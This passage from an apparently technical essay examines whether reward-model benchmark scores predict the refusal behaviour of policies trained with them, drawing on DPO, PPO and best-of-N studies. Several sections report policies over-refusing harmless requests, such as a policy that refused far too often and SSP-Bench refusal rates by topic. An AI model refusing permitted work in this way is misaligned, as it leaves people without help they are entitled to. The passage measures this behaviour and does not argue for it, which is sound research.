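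The link is still loose. Write f for the benchmark's refusal, c for its compliant answer, and m for the implied reward of f minus that of c. Rearranging the DPO reward gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(f)}{\pi(c)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} + \frac{m}{\beta}$$

Accuracy depends only on the sign of m, but the policy's preference also depends on the size of m and on how likely the starting model was to write each answer. If the starting model was a million times as likely to write the compliant answer as the refusal, and β is 0.1, m has to exceed 1.38 before the refusal becomes more likely. In addition, other models wrote both texts, and a policy may refuse in words the benchmark doesn't test.

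Combining two papers allows a partial test. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Tulu 2 13B on several preference datasets. For each dataset in the table, they made a DPO model and a reward model, then used the reward model to train a policy with PPO on prompts from the same dataset. RM-Bench later tested what are almost certainly the same DPO and reward models, since the base model and data sources match. The accuracies below come from RM-Bench. The policy safety scores come from Ivison and colleagues and average a test of toxic text and a test of refusals on XSTest.

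| Dataset | Reward model, should refuse | Reward model, should respond | PPO policy, safety | DPO model, should refuse | DPO model, should respond | DPO policy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 89.0 | 65.5 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 58.5 | 93.4 |
| Nectar | 84.6 | 61.6 | 92.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 93.3 |
| StackExchange | 50.1 | 81.1 | 92.6 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.3 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 67.3 |

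(Chatbot Arena supplied 20,465 pairs and the other datasets 60,908 each. The starting policy's safety score was 91.8.)

For both training methods, reward models with higher should-refuse accuracy yield policies that are at least as safe. But the accuracy gap between two reward models is a poor predictor of the safety gap between their policies. The HH-RLHF reward model is 39 points more accurate than the StackExchange one, yet their policies differ in safety by only 0.2. The StackExchange and Chatbot Arena reward models are both near chance and only 3 points apart in accuracy, but their policies differ in safety by 13.

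The training prompts are a likely reason. StackExchange consists of technical and general questions, so the policy would rarely have seen a request where the reward model's failure to detect harm could matter. Chatbot Arena's prompts come from people trying out chatbots, and some presumably asked for things a model should refuse.

With DPO, the one model that does very badly on harmful requests also has by far the least safe policy, which is roughly what the quick check is meant to predict. But four datasets are too few to establish a correlation. The safety score also averages toxicity with both kinds of refusal error, so it can't be used to test whether the should-respond column predicts a policy's over-refusal.

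### Four reward models choosing among the same answers

Ivison and colleagues also came closest to testing refusals directly. They sampled 16 answers to each XSTest prompt from Tulu 2 13B before any preference training, and used each of four reward models to select one. Two had been trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of GPT-4's judgements, and the other two on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

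| Reward model | RewardBench Safety | Chat Hard | XSTest F1 of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 52.2 | 49.3 | 84.6 |
| 13B, mixture | 85.9 | 61.2 | 86.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 63.7 | 60.5 | 86.3 |
| 70B, mixture | 83.3 | 52.2 | 85.6 |
| *No reward model* | | | 85.3 |

The Safety scores span 34 points, while the XSTest results span less than 2, or roughly eight of the 450 prompts. The 70B UltraFeedback model, with a Safety score of 64, did at least as well on XSTest as the two models that scored above 80. This is despite 404 of RewardBench's 740 safety items using XSTest prompts, an overlap that should have made the Safety score more predictive here.

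The policy may simply not have given the reward models much to choose from. If it refuses a prompt with probability q, the chance that 16 answers include both a refusal and a compliant answer is

$$1 - q^{16} - (1-q)^{16}$$

In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model can change whether the final answer is a refusal only if the 16 answers include both refusals and compliant answers. This is practically certain when the policy complies 50% of the time, but the chance falls to 15% when it complies 99% of the time and to 1.6% at 99.9%. Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect when refusals are this rare, since it can make them more common over many updates.

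The F1 score could also hide a real shift. It is calculated from the number of unsafe prompts refused (TP), safe prompts refused (FP) and unsafe prompts answered (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose one policy refuses 180 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 38 of the 250 safe ones, and another refuses 155 of the unsafe prompts and 5 of the safe ones. Both have an F1 score of 86.1, but the first has an over-refusal rate of 15% and an under-refusal rate of 10%, compared with 2% and 22.5% for the second. Training against the four reward models could therefore have changed refusal rates in opposite directions without much effect on the F1 score.

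When Ivison and colleagues used these reward models for PPO with UltraFeedback prompts, RewardBench scores again predicted little about the resulting policies. The policy trained with the 13B UltraFeedback model had a safety score of 91.8, the same as before training, even though that reward model was barely above chance on RewardBench's Safety category. Across all 11 of their policy benchmarks, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the policy with the lowest average (61.6), while the one with the lowest RewardBench score (61.0) produced the second-best policy (62.2).

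### RewardBench 2's own tests

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tasks. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and open-ended chat, and none measured refusals.

The correlation is high partly because Malik and colleagues deliberately used a weaker policy to generate the answers. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the reward model's choice to matter. The correlation should therefore be lower for a team with a strong policy.

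A correlation across 113 very different models is also a weak guide to which of two similar models will perform better. If the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 12 points (an assumed figure) and both measures are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two reward models 3 points apart would give better best-of-16 results only about 62% of the time. Changing the weight of refusal pairs usually produces score differences of about 3 points.

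The reinforcement learning experiments used 17 reward models to train policies. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on the nine tasks in this test.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
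| Tulu-based, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very bad reward model produces a very bad policy, but policy performance levels off above a benchmark score of about 50. Among the nine models in the top row, the correlation between benchmark score and policy average is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

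Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also best at choosing among 16 answers, but the policy trained with it gained only 0.4 points. That reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family, and Malik and colleagues conclude that the two should share a lineage. The prompts also matter, since reward models trained only on Skywork data produced worse policies when PPO used prompts from the Tulu data.

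The same pattern appears with the Safety category alone. Matching the runs by learning rate and number of passes gives Safety scores for several of the reward models. Five of the models in the top row scored between 65 and 82 on Safety, and their policies average between 59.5 and 60.7. The two Skywork-only models scored 88 and 91 on Safety but produced weaker policies. A team could therefore change its data in a way that substantially raises its reward model's Safety score and end up with a weaker policy.

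None of this shows how refusals changed. Malik and colleagues report only an average score across the nine tasks, with no separate safety result, so two policies that both average 60 could differ greatly in how often they refuse.

### Random label noise moves every score together

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did separate the categories. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

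For each pair, they trained one policy on the substitute and another on the standard, and compared how far the standard's score J rose:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{standard}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

If training on the standard raises the average score from 1.0 to 3.0, and training on the substitute raises it to 2.2, the ratio of the gains is 0.6. The rank correlation between this ratio and a substitute's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Policies from equally accurate reward models still differed considerably.

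The next table shows how well accuracy in one category predicted the outcome on another category's prompts.

| Accuracy measured on | Safety prompts, best-of-N | Safety prompts, PPO | Chat prompts, best-of-N | Chat prompts, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Chat Hard | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Chat | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Chat Hard accuracy predicts the outcome on safety prompts about as well as Safety accuracy does, and Safety accuracy predicts the outcome on chat prompts better than Chat accuracy does. This is because the reward models differ in how many of their labels were flipped at random. Random flips damage every skill, so accuracy in any category mostly reflects how noisy the labels were.

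Upweighting refusal pairs tends to raise accuracy on harmful requests and lower it on harmless ones, so we can't predict its effect on a policy from correlations across models whose skills all rise and fall together. The outcome measure is also another reward model's score. If that model undervalued refusals, a policy that refused too rarely would still score well.

Wen and colleagues also found that, for best-of-N, the most predictive test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, which pushes the policy further, the most predictive pairs compared an excellent answer with a middling one. RewardBench's safety items mostly contrast more starkly different answers, such as a full answer and a one-sentence refusal. Pairing a good answer with a hedged, partly helpful one might better predict over-refusal after reinforcement learning, but nobody seems to have tried this.

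As Wen and colleagues paraphrased more of the test prompts, reward model accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results, while its correlation with best-of-N results was more stable. This matters because a team's own users will rarely phrase requests the way a benchmark does.

### Studies that leave refusals out

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports a similar finding, though it did not measure refusals either. It trained T5 models (small language models that predate modern chatbots) to answer questions, rewarding relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

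Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checked it against policies trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. One part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other uses five tasks with checkable answers, in science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Voters' dislike of refusals could influence the Arena part, but PPE doesn't score it separately. Malik and colleagues also ran their 17 reward models on PPE. On the Arena votes, the five models that were poorly matched to the policy scored 61.0 to 63.5, and the nine that were well matched scored 59.5 to 63.5, so a team couldn't have used PPE to detect the mismatch either.

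RMB, another benchmark from 2024, keeps helpfulness and harmlessness in separate sets, so a team can see when one rises while the other falls. Its prompts come from real chatbot conversations, a language model judges the answers, and its check against later use relies on best-of-N. Its rankings can differ sharply from RewardBench's. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8 on RewardBench and 60.2 on RMB, while InternLM2-7B-Reward scores 87.6 and 67.1, so a team choosing between the two would pick a different model depending on which benchmark it used.

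Razin and colleagues' result on the spread of scores explains one way that accuracy can mislead. A policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives nearly the same score to all its answers, even if the ranking is perfect. With only two possible answers, a policy that refuses with probability q and a refusal margin of m, the expected reward rises with the log-odds of refusing at a rate of

$$q\,(1-q)\,m$$

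If the policy refuses a harmful request 2% of the time, a margin of 2 gives a rate of 0.039, and a margin of 0.1 gives 0.002. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, but the policy initially learns to refuse twenty times as fast from the one with the larger margin. Razin and colleagues' argument is about rewards in general, but applied to refusals, it suggests that upweighting could speed up learning to refuse by widening margins that were already positive, even after should-refuse accuracy has reached its ceiling.

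*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of the field, cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of a reward model predict later performance better than averages do. For refusals, the obvious pessimistic measure is the lower of should-refuse and should-respond accuracy. By this measure, StableLM-2-12B-Chat would score 57, its accuracy on harmless requests, instead of its Safety average of 83.

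### What the Safety average can predict

No published study seems to correlate reward models' should-respond or should-refuse accuracy with the refusal rates of policies trained with them. Judgements about what an individual score predicts about a policy therefore rest mostly on indirect evidence.

A very low Safety average is a reason to expect under-refusal if the policy will train on harmful prompts. The Chatbot Arena policies lost 12 and 24 points of safety this way. A low average matters less if the policy already refuses well and its training prompts are mostly harmless, as with the UltraFeedback policy that kept its score of 91.8. Above that low range, a few extra points probably predict very little.

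The Safety average is almost no guide to over-refusal, and RewardBench 2's Safety category, which rewards only refusals, can bear only on under-refusal.

Even under-refusal depends on whether a team counts harmful content or compliance with harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) graded fine-tuned Llama models on both. Compliance was generally higher than harm, since many answers were neither refusals nor dangerous. In the 1-billion-parameter model, harmful content fell between the first and fifth pass over the data while compliance rose. A team counting harmful content would say that this model was becoming safer, while a team counting compliance would say that it was refusing too little. Should-refuse accuracy on pairs that set a refusal against a plainly harmful answer can't predict both outcomes.

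### What should-respond accuracy can predict

Should-respond accuracy is most directly connected to over-refusal. If a reward model scores refusals above good answers to harmless prompts, the policy gets more reward for refusing them. The roughly matching results for the GPT-2 large reward model and DPO policy fit this, but they come from one model size and two separate papers, so the match may be a coincidence.

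A high score is weaker evidence that a policy will behave well. OpenAI's first human-data reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts nearly as high as helpful answers on average, and the policy trained with it refused far too often. A reward model with such thin margins can still rank most pairs correctly, so this one's should-respond accuracy might have looked acceptable. After the team corrected the data, the new policy still refused about 15% of harmless prompts.

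RewardBench and RM-Bench also cover a narrow range of should-respond prompts, all of which come from XSTest. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared policies' XSTest results with their refusals of newly generated harmless questions near the boundary, and found a weak negative correlation (Kendall's τ of −0.16). If a policy's own XSTest result doesn't predict its over-refusal on other prompts, a reward model's accuracy on XSTest is unlikely to predict it either.

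The topics of the questions help to explain the mismatch. In *SSP-Bench*, policies refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A reward model might correctly favour answering a question about killing a computer process but still favour refusing a history student's question about a massacre.

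Should-refuse accuracy may also predict over-refusal. Among the policies in *SSP-Bench*, those that were safer on harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. The policies in the benchmark differ in much more than their reward models, so upweighted refusal pairs needn't be the cause. But the correlation is a reason to check harmless requests whenever should-refuse accuracy rises.

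For the invented team, the drop from 93 to 87 on harmless requests makes some increase in over-refusal more likely. The team can't estimate the over-refusal rate from this drop, because the rate also depends on how often the policy refused harmless requests before this training and on any other rewards used in it.

### What Chat Hard can predict

Chat Hard does not directly measure either kind of refusal error, since its items hardly involve refusals. Where it correlates with safety outcomes, the reason is probably general quality. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, it predicted results on safety prompts because label noise had damaged everything together. Among Ivison and colleagues' four reward models, its correlation with XSTest F1 is 0.93, compared with 0.60 for the Safety average, but four models are far too few to draw a conclusion.

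How well Chat Hard predicts other behaviour is also uncertain. Malik and colleagues found that its successor, Focus, correlated less with their seven best-of-N tasks than most other categories did. They point out that those tasks don't directly test the skill, so the low correlation doesn't make Focus worthless. A reward model that loses points on Chat Hard could plausibly train a policy to write polished answers that miss part of the question, and neither a refusal count nor a mathematics test would detect this problem.

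A higher Chat Hard score doesn't rule out over-refusal either. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models did best on Chat Hard but favoured refusal almost everywhere.
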